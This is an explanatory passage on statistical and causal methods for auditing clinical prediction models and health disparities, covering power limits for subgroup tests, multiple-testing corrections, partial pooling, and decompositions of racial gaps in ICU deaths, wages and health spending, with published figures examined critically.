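The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that a test on a given number of patients would usually find. "Usually" conventionally means 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. For two groups of equal size and a 5% significance level,

minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of relevant patients in each group (for a false-negative rate, those with the outcome). The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

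With a 30% error rate, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,300 patients in each group who count toward that rate (2.8² × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05²). An audit of missed cases counts only patients who have the outcome, so if 5% have it, each group needs about 26,000 patients in total. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many patients.

| Relevant patients in each group | Minimum detectable gap at a 30% error rate |
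|---|---|
| 10 | 57 points |
| 30 | 33 points |
| 100 | 18 points |
| 300 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 5,000 | 3 points |

If the groups differ in size, 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ replaces 2/*n*. Comparing 100 Black patients with 10,000 white patients instead of 100 lowers the detectable gap from 18 points to 13, but adding more white patients would make almost no difference.

Some subgroups are so small that no result could be significant. Suppose a model misses 30% of cases overall. In a subgroup with two cases, it would miss both 9% of the time by chance, so even a 100% miss rate wouldn't be significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for differences in how often a model gives each group a negative prediction.

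Clinical audits often have too few patients in each subgroup. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that only 57 of 156 clinical subgroups had enough patients for its test. The test looked for disagreement between two models, not error gaps between groups, but small subgroups are a problem for both. In the paper's simulations, standard confidence intervals were too narrow for groups of fewer than about 100.

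A non-significant result doesn't show that two groups have equal error rates. To conclude that the gap is under 5 percentage points, the auditor needs a confidence interval for the gap that lies entirely between −5 and 5. At a 30% error rate, that takes about 1,400 relevant patients per group, even if the true gap is zero.

### Detection in simulated patients

The KAISEN benchmark shows how this limit affects the results of an audit. Because its patients are simulated, Roy and colleagues could build in gaps and see which ones their audit detected. For each of 16 diseases, they generated cohorts of 12,000 patients and gave each patient a hidden socioeconomic level, with a different average for each race. They derived income, education and neighbourhood deprivation from that level, and insurance from the level and the patient's age. They withheld the 15 audited attributes from the prediction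 model, but gave it clinical measurements that they had inflated for disadvantaged patients without changing those patients' true risk.

For each attribute, Roy and colleagues compared true-positive and false-positive rates between every pair of groups and kept the largest difference. They then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome to see how often chance would produce a difference that large. The 15 attributes and three pairs of attributes gave 78 subgroups, with a median of 308 test patients each. The smallest subgroup defined by a pair of attributes, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

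| Attribute | Groups | Cases in smallest group | Largest gap (points) | Minimum detectable gap (points) | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 12 | 51.1 | 52 | 16 of 16 |
| Insurance | 4 | 39 | 50.9 | 29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 5 | 9 | 27.4 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 2 | 123 | 18.5 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 4 | 30 | 11.3 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 2 | 112 | 9.5 | 17 | 16 of 16 |
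| Sex | 2 | 149 | 3.4 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

The race gap was larger than the food security gap but was significant in fewer diseases, because race had five groups and the smallest contained only about nine cases. Across all 15 attributes, the rank correlation between gap size and the number of diseases with a significant result was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable gap raised the correlation to 0.78.

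Roy and colleagues call an attribute underpowered if its gap is smaller than its detectable gap, as it is for 12 of the 15. Yet several of these, including income and disability, had significant gaps in every disease. One likely reason is that the case counts seem to describe a single cohort, while the tests pooled three. Three times as many patients would shrink the detectable gap by a factor of √3. Only six attributes would then be underpowered, including all five that failed to reach significance in at least one disease. An auditor can use the ratio of the gap to the detectable gap to rank attributes by how easy their gaps are to detect, but shouldn't treat a ratio of 1 as a strict cutoff.

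The paper's power table also doesn't match its formula, which is safer to use. At 8,000 patients per group, the table contradicts itself by giving a minimum detectable gap of 1.6 points but only 73% power to detect a gap of 5 points.

These gaps are not evidence about real hospitals, where income may matter more or less than race. KAISEN is also meant to diagnose the cause of a gap, which is a separate problem from detecting one.

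### Why intersectional gaps are always at least as large

Studies often report that gaps between intersectional subgroups were larger than gaps by race or sex alone. This has to be so, or at best the two are equal. Black patients' error rate is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and Black men, and white patients' rate is a weighted average in the same way. If Black patients have the higher rate,

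highest rate among Black subgroups ≥ Black patients' rate

lowest rate among white subgroups ≤ white patients' rate

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the largest gap between subgroups is at least as large as the gap between Black and white patients. The same argument works for any attribute and any number of groups. It holds for any measure that is a share of patients, such as a false-positive rate, but not for AUC, because a group's AUC isn't an average of its subgroups' AUCs. It can also fail if the auditor drops small subgroups.

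Splitting the same cases into more subgroups widens the largest gap expected by chance. Suppose a model's true miss rate is 30% in every subgroup and an auditor divides 1,000 cases evenly among them. The largest observed gap in miss rates would average about 2 percentage points with two subgroups, 6 with four, 12 with eight and 34 with 32.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that every common summary of gaps across groups is biased upward. Ordinary bootstrapping doesn't fix this bias, because resampling adds a second round of chance variation. In a simulation of 100 groups with identical true performance, the usual 95% intervals never contained the true gap of zero.

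Lum and colleagues measure the variance of error rates across groups instead of the largest gap, because the bias in a variance is known. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates, so an analyst can subtract the sampling variance. For bootstrap samples, the analyst subtracts roughly twice as much. The corrected confidence intervals contained the true variance in 93% to 99.7% of simulations. When Lum and colleagues audited a model that predicts income from census data, the usual intervals indicated clear differences in true-positive rates by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

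### Three models from All of Us

Published results from FairLogue, a software toolkit for intersectional audits, so far cover three prediction tasks, all using the national All of Us research cohort. In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) predicted which patients with glaucoma would need surgery within six months of diagnosis. In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (2026), they predicted bleeding in people taking common antidepressants and strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The table gives the gaps for the two tasks with published figures.

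| | Glaucoma surgery | Stroke within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,880 | 11,160 |
| With the outcome | 726 | 977 |
| Gap in share of cases caught, by race | 8.0 points | 1.8 points |
| By gender | 16.6 points | 3.2 points |
| By race and gender together | 33.2 points | 9.4 points |
| Gap in false-positive rate, by race | 10.3 points | 10.1 points |
| By gender | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
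| By race and gender together | 14.6 points | 10.3 points |

Souligne and Subbian conclude that single-attribute audits can underestimate disparities. The gaps do grow when the attributes are combined, but they would always be at least as large as the single-attribute gaps.

The glaucoma model caught 78% of surgeries among white women, 72% among Black men, 66% among Black women and 45% among white men. The largest gap, 33 points, is between white women and white men, so it isn't a case of disadvantages adding up for Black women. The pattern still looks intersectional, because the model caught more surgeries among white women than white men but fewer among Black women than Black men (by 6 points).

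An auditor can test that contrast directly. If surgery was as common in the test data as in the full cohort, each white group had about 45 surgeries, and the Black groups had about 32 and 24. With those counts, the two gender gaps differ by 39 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 70. This is moderate evidence of a real interaction, though probably weaker than it looks. The test groups contain more people than the 20% of the cohort held out for testing, possibly because Souligne and Subbian added copies of some patients to balance their data. If copies reached the test set, the interval should be wider.

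The stroke gap is much less certain. The 2,383 test patients had 353 strokes, so if strokes were equally common in each group, Black women and Black men had about 50 each. At a 30% miss rate, comparing one of those groups with white patients of one gender could reliably detect only gaps of about 21 percentage points or more. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 11 points between the highest and lowest miss rates among the four groups, more than the 9.4 observed. Even with all 977 strokes in the cohort, the smallest reliably detectable gap would be about 16 points.

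Souligne and Subbian studied bleeding in 12,850 participants, 667 of whom bled within 90 days. Gaps in false-positive rates were small, though gaps in the share of bleeds caught were larger. They audited each of four drugs separately, which made the subgroups for each drug very small. Black men taking citalopram, for example, would have had only about six bleeds if they bled at the average rate.

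### Comparing with randomised group membership

FairLogue also tests whether gaps are larger than they would be if group membership were random. The method comes from *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2022). An analyst shuffles the race and gender labels many times and recalculates the gaps each time. The u-value is the share of shuffles in which the real gap exceeds the shuffled one by more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 points, a u-value of 0.9 means that the real gap was more than 10 points larger in 90% of shuffles.

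Wastvedt and colleagues start by assuming that a model's unfairness exceeds the tolerance, so a model needs a low u-value to pass. They did this so that developers couldn't present a failure to find bias as proof of fairness. When they audited a COVID-19 model on 3,519 patients grouped by age and race, both the average gap and the largest gap had high u-values, mostly because of differences between older and younger patients.

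Souligne and Subbian found u-values close to zero for glaucoma and stroke. For missed bleeds, the u-values for the average gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.315, and those for the largest gap were higher for most of the drugs. They still concluded that most of the differences were similar to those seen when subgroup membership is random, partly because the subgroups' confidence intervals overlapped. With so few bleeds in some cells, the intervals would probably overlap even if the true rates differed substantially.

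The glaucoma result is puzzling because, with about 150 surgeries in the test data, shuffling the labels should produce a largest gap of about 17 points on average, far below the observed 33. The toolkit's test probably didn't use the 33-point gap. The version of FairLogue used here calculates error rates from probabilities of surgery rather than directly from recorded surgeries. A model estimates those probabilities from the patients' covariates, such as vital signs and other illnesses, so the result is conditional on the covariates. Souligne and Subbian interpret it to mean that patients with similar covariates are equally likely to get a correct prediction whatever their group.

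The absence of a racial gap after conditioning on another variable doesn't show that a model is fair. Suppose a model misses 20% of needed surgeries among patients who have had regular eye examinations and 60% among those who haven't, regardless of race. If 80% of white patients and 40% of Black patients have had regular examinations, the model misses 28% of needed surgeries among white patients and 44% among Black patients. There is no racial gap among patients with the same examination status. But if Black patients have fewer examinations because of poor insurance or discrimination, examinations are a mediator, and conditioning on them hides a 16-point gap that racism helped cause.

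Souligne and Subbian suggest that the disparities in their models may come from other illnesses or socioeconomic factors rather than "direct model discrimination". Even if they are right, the models still miss these patients. Souligne and Subbian also warn that u-values tend towards zero whenever group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, whether or not the model is fair.

Calling these results counterfactual poses a further problem. Wastvedt and colleagues used the term for what would have happened to a patient without treatment, because treating high-risk patients can prevent the outcome that the model predicted. They avoided asking what would have happened if the patient had been of a different race, because the assumptions behind that question are hard to defend. In FairLogue's more general version, the hypothetical change is to group membership instead of treatment. The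 FairLogue team accepts that the results are diagnostics for a model, not causal effects.

### Testing many subgroups at once

An auditor who tests 32 subgroups at the 5% level has about an 81% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no gaps exist. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.16%. But finding a 5-point gap then takes about 2,700 relevant patients per group instead of 1,300.

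*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends this correction for independent groups and does not address overlapping ones. The guarantee also holds for overlapping groups, such as Black patients and uninsured patients, because it relies only on adding up each group's chance of a false alarm. However, the correction is then stricter than necessary.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups, and not the chance of having any. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps for an audit:

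1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*th p-value with (*k*/*m*) × 5%.
3. Find the largest *k* that passes, and flag that subgroup and every one before it.

For example, suppose eight subgroups have these p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.013 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.019 | Yes |
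| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.031 | No |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.038 | No |
| 7 | 0.450 | 0.044 | No |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.050 | No |

The procedure flags four subgroups. These include the second, which misses its own limit, because a later subgroup meets its limit. Bonferroni would flag only the first, and uncorrected tests would flag five. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that in large samples the guarantee holds for groups that don't overlap, and for overlapping groups if the model's error is a yes-or-no measure, such as a missed case.

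Corrections for multiple comparisons only work if the auditor counts every comparison, including those left out of the final report. It helps to choose the subgroups and tests before looking at the results. Roy and colleagues chose their 15 single attributes and three intersections in advance, but planned significance tests only for the single attributes. Race crossed with insurance had the largest gap in the benchmark, 70 points, but its smallest cell contained about three cases. Roy and colleagues reported this gap without a p-value and didn't claim it as a finding.

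### Borrowing information from similar patients

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't make the estimate for a small cell any more precise. To do that without collecting more data, an analyst can use similar patients. Six Hispanic women over 80 say little about the model's errors in that cell, but the sample also contains other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. Partial pooling combines what the cell shows with what those patients would lead one to expect:

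pooled estimate = *E* + *w*(*O* − *E*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *O* is the observed error rate in the cell, *E* is the rate expected from similar patients, and *τ* is how far a cell's true rate typically is from its expected rate. Suppose the expected miss rate is 30%, *τ* is 5 points, and the model misses 60% of the cases in a cell. If the cell has 10 cases, *w* is 0.11 and the pooled estimate is 33%. If it has 400 cases, *w* is 0.83 and the estimate is 55%.

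Herlihy and colleagues tested several such methods on the diabetes data from 130 US hospitals. They treated the error rates in about 74,000 admissions as the truth, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and checked how close each method's estimates came to those rates. Their own method is a regression on race, sex, age and clinical features, with a separate term for each of the 32 cells. A penalty keeps each term near zero unless the data support a larger value. Their method and two simpler forms of pooling were much more accurate than the usual approach of estimating each cell separately, especially in cells of 25 patients or fewer. Confidence intervals from the regression were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should.

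Pooling can hide the unusual harms that an intersectional audit is meant to find. It treats a small cell as similar to the patients who share some of its attributes, so it pulls the cell's estimate toward theirs. If the model really misses 60% of cases in the cell with 10 cases, a pooled estimate of 33% understates the problem. Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average across cells, but not necessarily in the cell where the model performs worst.

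A poorly chosen pooling model can also be less accurate than no pooling. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) modelled the distribution of risk scores in each group and derived the performance measures from it. This helped most in small groups, both in simulated patients and in the same diabetes records. But when the simulated scores depended on combinations of attributes, such as race with age, a model that only added up the attributes' effects estimated AUC less accurately than the usual method. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the pooling model on held-out data and using separate estimates if it fits badly. Herlihy and colleagues compared several methods and found that the intervals from Miller and colleagues' method were too narrow.

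Researchers in public health use a related method called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy), which *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* explains for yes-or-no and continuous outcomes. *A Multilevel Analysis of HIV Care Outcomes Across Age, Race, and Housing* applies it to US women veterans in up to 18 strata, such as older Hispanic women without housing. That study concerns outcome gaps, but an auditor could use the same approach for error gaps by taking the patients who had the outcome and modelling whether the prediction model missed each one:

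log-odds of a miss = average + effect of age + effect of race + effect of housing + stratum effect

The stratum effects measure what the separate attributes don't explain. Analysts usually assume these effects follow a bell curve around zero, and the width of the curve shows how much the strata differ beyond the sum of their attributes' separate effects. The width addresses intersectionality more directly than the largest gap does, although with 18 strata the estimate of the width is uncertain.

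If the hospital's own records are too sparse, data from elsewhere may help. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) adds data from outside patients to its audit of the COVID-19 model. These patients' covariates and group membership are known, but they have no predictions or recorded outcomes. This approach requires assuming that the outside patients resemble the hospital's own in the relevant ways.

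Some subgroup comparisons remain uncertain even with pooling. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found that false-positive rates differed by race, sex and age even after they accounted for clinical features. They found no detectable differences in false-negative rates, which matter more for a readmission model. The intervals were still wide after pooling, and the researchers concluded that their sample was too small to tell whether the model missed patients equally often in every group.

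## Splitting an outcome gap into causal pathways

Much of an error gap between groups may follow from a difference in outcome rates, as the first section's formula showed. To explain the gap, an auditor then has to find out why one group of patients dies or returns to hospital more often than another. Researchers divide the outcome gap into parts, one for each kind of causal pathway. The arithmetic is similar to that for splitting an error gap into composition and within-stratum parts, but interpreting each part as a causal effect requires further assumptions.

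Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, divided gaps in deaths among intensive care patients in Australia and Boston. They sorted their variables into a protected attribute, confounders, mediators and an outcome, an arrangement they call the standard fairness model. The gap then has three parts:

- The confounded part comes from characteristics that are associated with race or ethnicity but that the researchers assume it doesn't cause. They put age and sex here, and socioeconomic status where they had it.
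- The indirect part comes from mediators, which here are chronic illness, the reason for admission and the severity of the illness.
- The direct part is the difference that remains between patients with the same recorded values of all these variables. It includes every pathway the researchers didn't measure, so "direct" is a slightly misleading name.

To define the parts exactly, write *x*₁ for the majority group, *x*₀ for the minority group and *Y* for death. *W*(*x*₀) is the illness a patient would have as a member of the minority, and *Y*(*x*₁, *W*(*x*₀)) is what would happen to a patient who belonged to the majority but had that illness. Then

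direct = E[*Y*(*x*₁, *W*(*x*₀)) − *Y*(*x*₀, *W*(*x*₀)) | *x*₀]

indirect = E[*Y*(*x*₁, *W*(*x*₁)) − *Y*(*x*₁, *W*(*x*₀)) | *x*₀]

confounded = E[*Y*(*x*₁, *W*(*x*₁)) | *x*₁] − E[*Y*(*x*₁, *W*(*x*₁)) | *x*₀]

E[… | *x*₀] is an average over minority patients. Adding the three lines cancels the hypothetical terms and leaves the majority's death rate minus the minority's. Nobody can observe the hypothetical patients, so researchers estimate their death rates from majority patients of the same age, sex and illness.

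### Intensive care deaths in Australia and Boston

The Australian data cover 1,035,890 patients treated between 2018 and 2024, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous. The Boston data come from MIMIC-IV and cover 34,204 white and 4,640 Black patients. In Australia, 7.9% of Indigenous patients and 7.5% of other patients died in hospital. In Boston, the rates were 6.9% for Black patients and 7.7% for white patients. Plečko and colleagues subtract the minority's death rate from the majority's, so a positive difference means minority patients died less often.

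| Part of the gap (percentage points) | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Indirect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total | −0.4 | +0.8 |

Each of the three parts has the same sign in Australia as in Boston, but the totals have opposite signs because the indirect part outweighs the other two only in Australia.

The confounded part favours minority patients mainly because they were younger, by an average of 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 years in Boston. The indirect part works against them. More minority patients entered intensive care for a medical reason rather than surgery (69% of Indigenous patients and 45% of others in Australia, and 75% of Black patients and 60% of white patients in Boston). Medical and unplanned admissions have a higher risk of death. Minority patients also had worse chronic health in both places. Indigenous patients were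 more severely ill than others of the same age, but severity in Boston didn't clearly differ by race.

The same results can be expressed as death rates, starting with the minority group's actual rate and changing one factor at a time. The two middle rows come from adding up the published figures.

| Death rate | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Minority patients, actual | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| If they died as often as majority patients with the same characteristics and illness | 8.4% | 7.9% |
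| If they also had the same illnesses as majority patients with the same characteristics | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| Majority patients, actual | 7.5% | 7.7% |

Indigenous patients had a death rate of 7.9%. It would have been about 5.7% if they had fared like other patients of their age, sex and type of neighbourhood, so their disadvantage was about 2.2 points, although the raw gap was only 0.4 points. In Boston, Black patients appear to do better than white patients before adjusting for age and sex, but slightly worse afterwards, by about 0.3 points.

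The sizes of the parts are less comparable across the two places than their signs. The Australian data included a detailed prediction of each patient's risk of death. For Boston, Plečko and colleagues used a simpler score of organ failure and an index of chronic disease, and any illness these missed became part of the direct effect. They also found that the direct effect varied with patients' illnesses in both places, so its size would have been different if they had averaged it over majority patients, just as the within-stratum part of an error gap depends on the choice of standard.

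### Assumptions behind the parts

*Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a study of Black and white residents of Louisiana's industrial corridor, lists four assumptions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele set out for separating direct from indirect effects:

1. The analysis controls for every common cause of group membership and the outcome.
2. It controls for every common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Frailty that nobody recorded would violate this, for example, if it led to both emergency admission and death.
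3. It controls for every common cause of group membership and the mediator.
4. Group membership doesn't affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

The Louisiana researchers considered the first three conditions met because they had checked which of their variables were significantly associated, but that check can't detect an unmeasured common cause. They thought the fourth was harder to defend because a long history of racism may have introduced other factors.

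The fourth assumption usually fails for race because of factors such as income. Discrimination affects income, and low income can both make people ill and make them more likely to die of a given illness. *Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard direct and indirect effects can't be identified in this situation, so collecting data on more patients doesn't help.

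Biology can cause the same problem. *The mediating role of systemic inflammation and moderating role of racialization* examines whether inflammation helps explain racial gaps in dementia. Its data combine self-reported race with genetic ancestry, and its Black participants were more likely to carry a gene variant associated with both inflammation and dementia. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with a method that assigns each person a level of inflammation drawn at random from a group's distribution. This method doesn't need the fourth assumption, but it estimates what would happen if the groups had similar levels of inflammation, rather than tracing a pathway within each person.

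The estimates can also be wrong if the groups' characteristics barely overlap. To check for this, Plečko and colleagues removed the patients whose characteristics most strongly indicated their group, up to 5% of all patients, and the three parts of the gap hardly changed.

### The apparent survival advantage

Taken literally, the direct part means that belonging to a minority protects patients in intensive care. The advantage appeared among medical but not surgical admissions in both countries. Plečko and colleagues think a biological explanation is unlikely, because it should apply to surgical patients too and because Indigenous Australians and African Americans have very different ancestry. They propose that poor access to primary care brings minority patients into intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier.

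In an invented example, two kinds of pneumonia patient receive the same severity score, but one kind has a 20% risk of death and the other 5%. In the majority population, family doctors treat most of the milder cases, so 100 severe and 20 mild cases reach intensive care, and 21 of the 120 patients die (17.5%). In a minority population of the same size, 100 severe and 100 mild cases reach intensive care, and 25 of the 200 die (12.5%). At the same score, minority patients appear to have a risk of death 5 percentage points lower, although no patient's risk depends on their group and more minority patients died.

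Plečko and colleagues could test part of this explanation in Australia, because their database covers 98% of the country's intensive care units. After adjustment for age, Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery. They were 14% less likely to enter after elective surgery, which fits with poorer access to planned care. Among patients who left hospital alive, minority patients in both countries were also more likely to return to intensive care.

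The researchers then compared 12 combinations of age and admission type. The survival advantage tended to be larger where Indigenous people entered intensive care at especially high rates, with a correlation of 0.45. Their 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.68 reflects only the sampling of patients. Treating the 12 combinations as a sample gives an interval of about −0.2 to 0.8. The two sets of estimates also use slightly different age bands.

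Selection is therefore a plausible explanation, but the data don't prove it. Higher admission rates could also come from higher rates of disease, which Plečko and colleagues acknowledge they didn't account for. The study also counted only deaths in hospital, so a group whose members died more often after going home would appear to survive better than it did. The map the researchers built to monitor Indigenous admission rates by area is ambiguous in the same way. It shows that Indigenous people in part of outback Western Australia were up to ten times as likely as others to enter intensive care, but not how much of that excess better primary care would prevent.

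If selection does explain the advantage, the direct part isn't an effect of ethnicity, and the same selection could distort the other two parts.

A well-fitted model that predicted these deaths from the Boston variables but not race would overestimate Black patients' risk by a little under 1 point on average, because white patients make up 88% of the data. Adding race would correct the average but could make predictions less accurate for the sickest among them. In the pneumonia example, a model without race would predict a 14% risk for everyone with that score. A model with race would predict 12.5% for minority patients, which is further from the 20% risk of those who are severely ill. A better measure of severity would improve predictions for both groups.

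### Socioeconomic status as a confounder or a mediator

Plečko and colleagues matched Australian patients' postcodes to a census index of advantage and disadvantage, and treated the result as a confounder. They reasoned that their demographic variables "may not necessarily be causally influenced" by race or ethnicity. This is reasonable for sex, but much less so for an adult's postcode, which is more plausibly a mediator. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues cite the epidemiologists Kaufman and Cooper, who argue that all of a person's measured social circumstances come after race in a racially stratified society.

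Treating socioeconomic status as a mediator instead of a confounder would increase the estimated disadvantage of Indigenous patients relative to similar non-Indigenous patients. Indigenous patients lived in more disadvantaged areas on average, and Plečko and colleagues report that lower socioeconomic status raises the risk of death. The confounded part of +1.8 points is therefore a net figure, in which the benefit of being younger outweighs the harm of living in a poorer area. That harm would move to the indirect part if socioeconomic status were a mediator. If it amounted to 0.3 points, for example, the confounded part would become +2.1 points, the indirect part would become −3.0, and the disadvantage would grow from 2.2 to 2.5.

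The direct part, which looks like the most surprising finding, would stay at +0.5 because it compares patients who match on every recorded variable, whether the researchers call each one a confounder or a mediator. But the estimate of how much social disadvantage harms Indigenous patients is probably too low.

The choice also makes the two countries harder to compare. The Boston data contained no measure of socioeconomic status, so the indirect part includes illness caused by poverty. The Australian analysis compared patients from similar postcodes, which removed some of that illness from the indirect part. Plečko and colleagues argue that adding social data in Boston would make the direct advantage of Black patients larger, since they are more often poor and poverty raises mortality. But under their selection hypothesis, accounting for poverty could instead shrink the advantage, if poor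 people of any race also reach intensive care with milder, preventable conditions and so appear to survive unusually well.

Yu and colleagues recommend deciding explicitly which differences to adjust away, and call a variable allowable if there are good clinical and ethical grounds for removing group differences in it. Disease progression might qualify when the outcome is whether patients received a treatment. Income often would not, because income differences may be part of the inequality under study. Whether age is allowable also needs thought. Plečko and colleagues suggest that minority patients reach intensive care younger because of chronic illness and poor access to primary care. If so, part of the apparent benefit of their youth is a sign of earlier illness.

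### What a race coefficient means

Many studies fit a regression on race and social conditions and report the race coefficient, without dividing the gap into pathways. This coefficient is the difference in outcomes between racial groups when the other variables are equal. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) summarise in *Rejoinder* their argument that researchers can interpret this coefficient causally without imagining a change to anyone's race, and that its meaning depends on when in life the social conditions were measured.

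If the regression includes conditions in early childhood, the coefficient for race estimates the gap that would remain if Black children grew up in the same range of conditions as white children. If the regression also includes conditions in adulthood, the coefficient estimates the gap that would remain if Black and white people with similar childhoods had the same range of conditions as adults. Both interpretations require that nothing unmeasured affects both the social condition and the outcome. In either case, the coefficient isn't the "effect of race", because the remaining gap includes the effects of discrimination that the social change didn't address.

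### Equalising a social condition

An auditor who uses regression to estimate how much education contributes to a racial gap in outcomes has to decide whether to adjust for childhood poverty. Poverty affects both education and later outcomes, so leaving it out biases the estimate for education. But adjusting for it in the usual way removes the part of the gap that arises because Black children are more often poor. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) presents a method that corrects the bias but leaves the difference in childhood poverty in place.

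They applied it to American men aged 14 to 22 in 1979, using test scores from that period as a proxy for education. In 2006 or 2007, Black men's wages were about 34% lower than white men's (0.41 lower on a logarithmic scale). The table shows how much four hypothetical changes would reduce the gap.

| What is made equal | Starting gap | Remaining gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood socioeconomic status | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
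| Test scores, among men with the same childhood status | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Both | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores only | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |

Conventional mediation analysis gives the second row. It starts from a smaller gap because it compares men with equal childhoods. Under that change, a poor Black child would get the test scores typical of poor white children, so Black men would still have lower scores on average because more of them grew up poor. The last row comes from the new method, in which Black men's scores as a whole match white men's but their childhoods stay the same:

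remaining gap = *θ*₁ + (*θ*₂/*γ*₂)(*φ*₁ − *γ*₁)

Here *φ*₁ is the original gap of −0.41, *γ*₁ is the gap after accounting for childhood status (−0.30), and *θ*₁ is the gap after accounting for test scores as well (−0.11). The ratio *θ*₂/*γ*₂ is the share of childhood status's effect on wages that doesn't pass through test scores. The published figures imply a share of about 27%, so the remaining gap is −0.11 + 0.27 × (−0.11), or −0.14. If childhood status affected wages only through test scores, the last two rows would be identical.

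This estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.10, so a 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.34 to 0.06, which is consistent with anything from a small reduction to no gap at all. The method also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both test scores and wages among men of the same race, age and childhood status, but school quality and family connections could easily affect both. Jackson and VanderWeele add that the choice of hypothetical educational intervention matters greatly, since equalising years of schooling isn't the same as equalising test scores.

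An auditor could use the method to estimate how much a racial gap in readmissions would shrink if Black patients were as likely as white patients to have a car. Illness would complicate this estimate because it can both make people lose their cars and send them back to hospital.

### Whether race can have an effect

A more basic objection to the formulas that Plečko and colleagues use is that they refer to what would have happened to an Indigenous patient who was not Indigenous but had the same illness, and it isn't clear what that means. Being non-Indigenous from birth might have changed the patient's schooling, work and health, whereas a change on arrival at the hospital could affect little besides how staff treated them. For this reason, Yu and colleagues consider it meaningless to define hypothetical outcomes by race.

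One reply, given in the first section, is that a cause doesn't have to be something anyone could change. Another is to study only perceived race, for instance by varying the race stated on a job application. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* notes that even then, what counts as discrimination is somewhat unclear. Such experiments also can't measure the effects of living in a racist society for 60 years.

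VanderWeele, Robinson and Jackson avoid the problem by applying the hypothetical change to a social condition instead of race. Their approach works only for conditions that researchers can name and measure, so it doesn't estimate the total harm of racism. Readers who reject hypothetical changes of race can still use the Australian and Boston figures as adjusted comparisons. The death rate of 5.7%, for example, is the rate non-Indigenous patients would have with Indigenous patients' mix of ages, sexes and neighbourhoods.

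### Health spending by race

Ou, He and colleagues (2026) studied racial gaps in US health spending in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, using national survey data on 20,789 adults from 2009 and 19,508 from 2016. They treat race as a marker of social position. For each of several conditions, taken one at a time, they estimated how much typical spending in the lower-spending group would rise if that condition had the same distribution as in the higher-spending group, with everything else about how the lower-spending group's spending arises unchanged. The table gives their 2016 results for comparisons with white people, as ratios.

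| | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, education and employment | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| Having insurance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Smoking and physical activity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Health status | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| Gap left with the same conditions | 1.77 | 2.03 | 1.83 |
| Total gap | 2.08 | 2.56 | 3.37 |

The first row means that typical spending among Hispanic people would rise by 28% if their income, education and employment matched those of white people. White people's typical spending was 2.08 times that of Black people, and would still be 1.77 times as high among people with the same recorded conditions. The four conditions together therefore explain little of that gap. Ou and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from unmeasured conditions, early adversity or bias among health workers, but their data can't separate these.

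The ratios don't multiply to the total. For Hispanic people, the product of the first five is about 4.1, well above the total of 3.37, because each ratio comes from changing one thing while holding the others at their original values. An auditor who presented the ratios as shares of the gap would count some of it twice.

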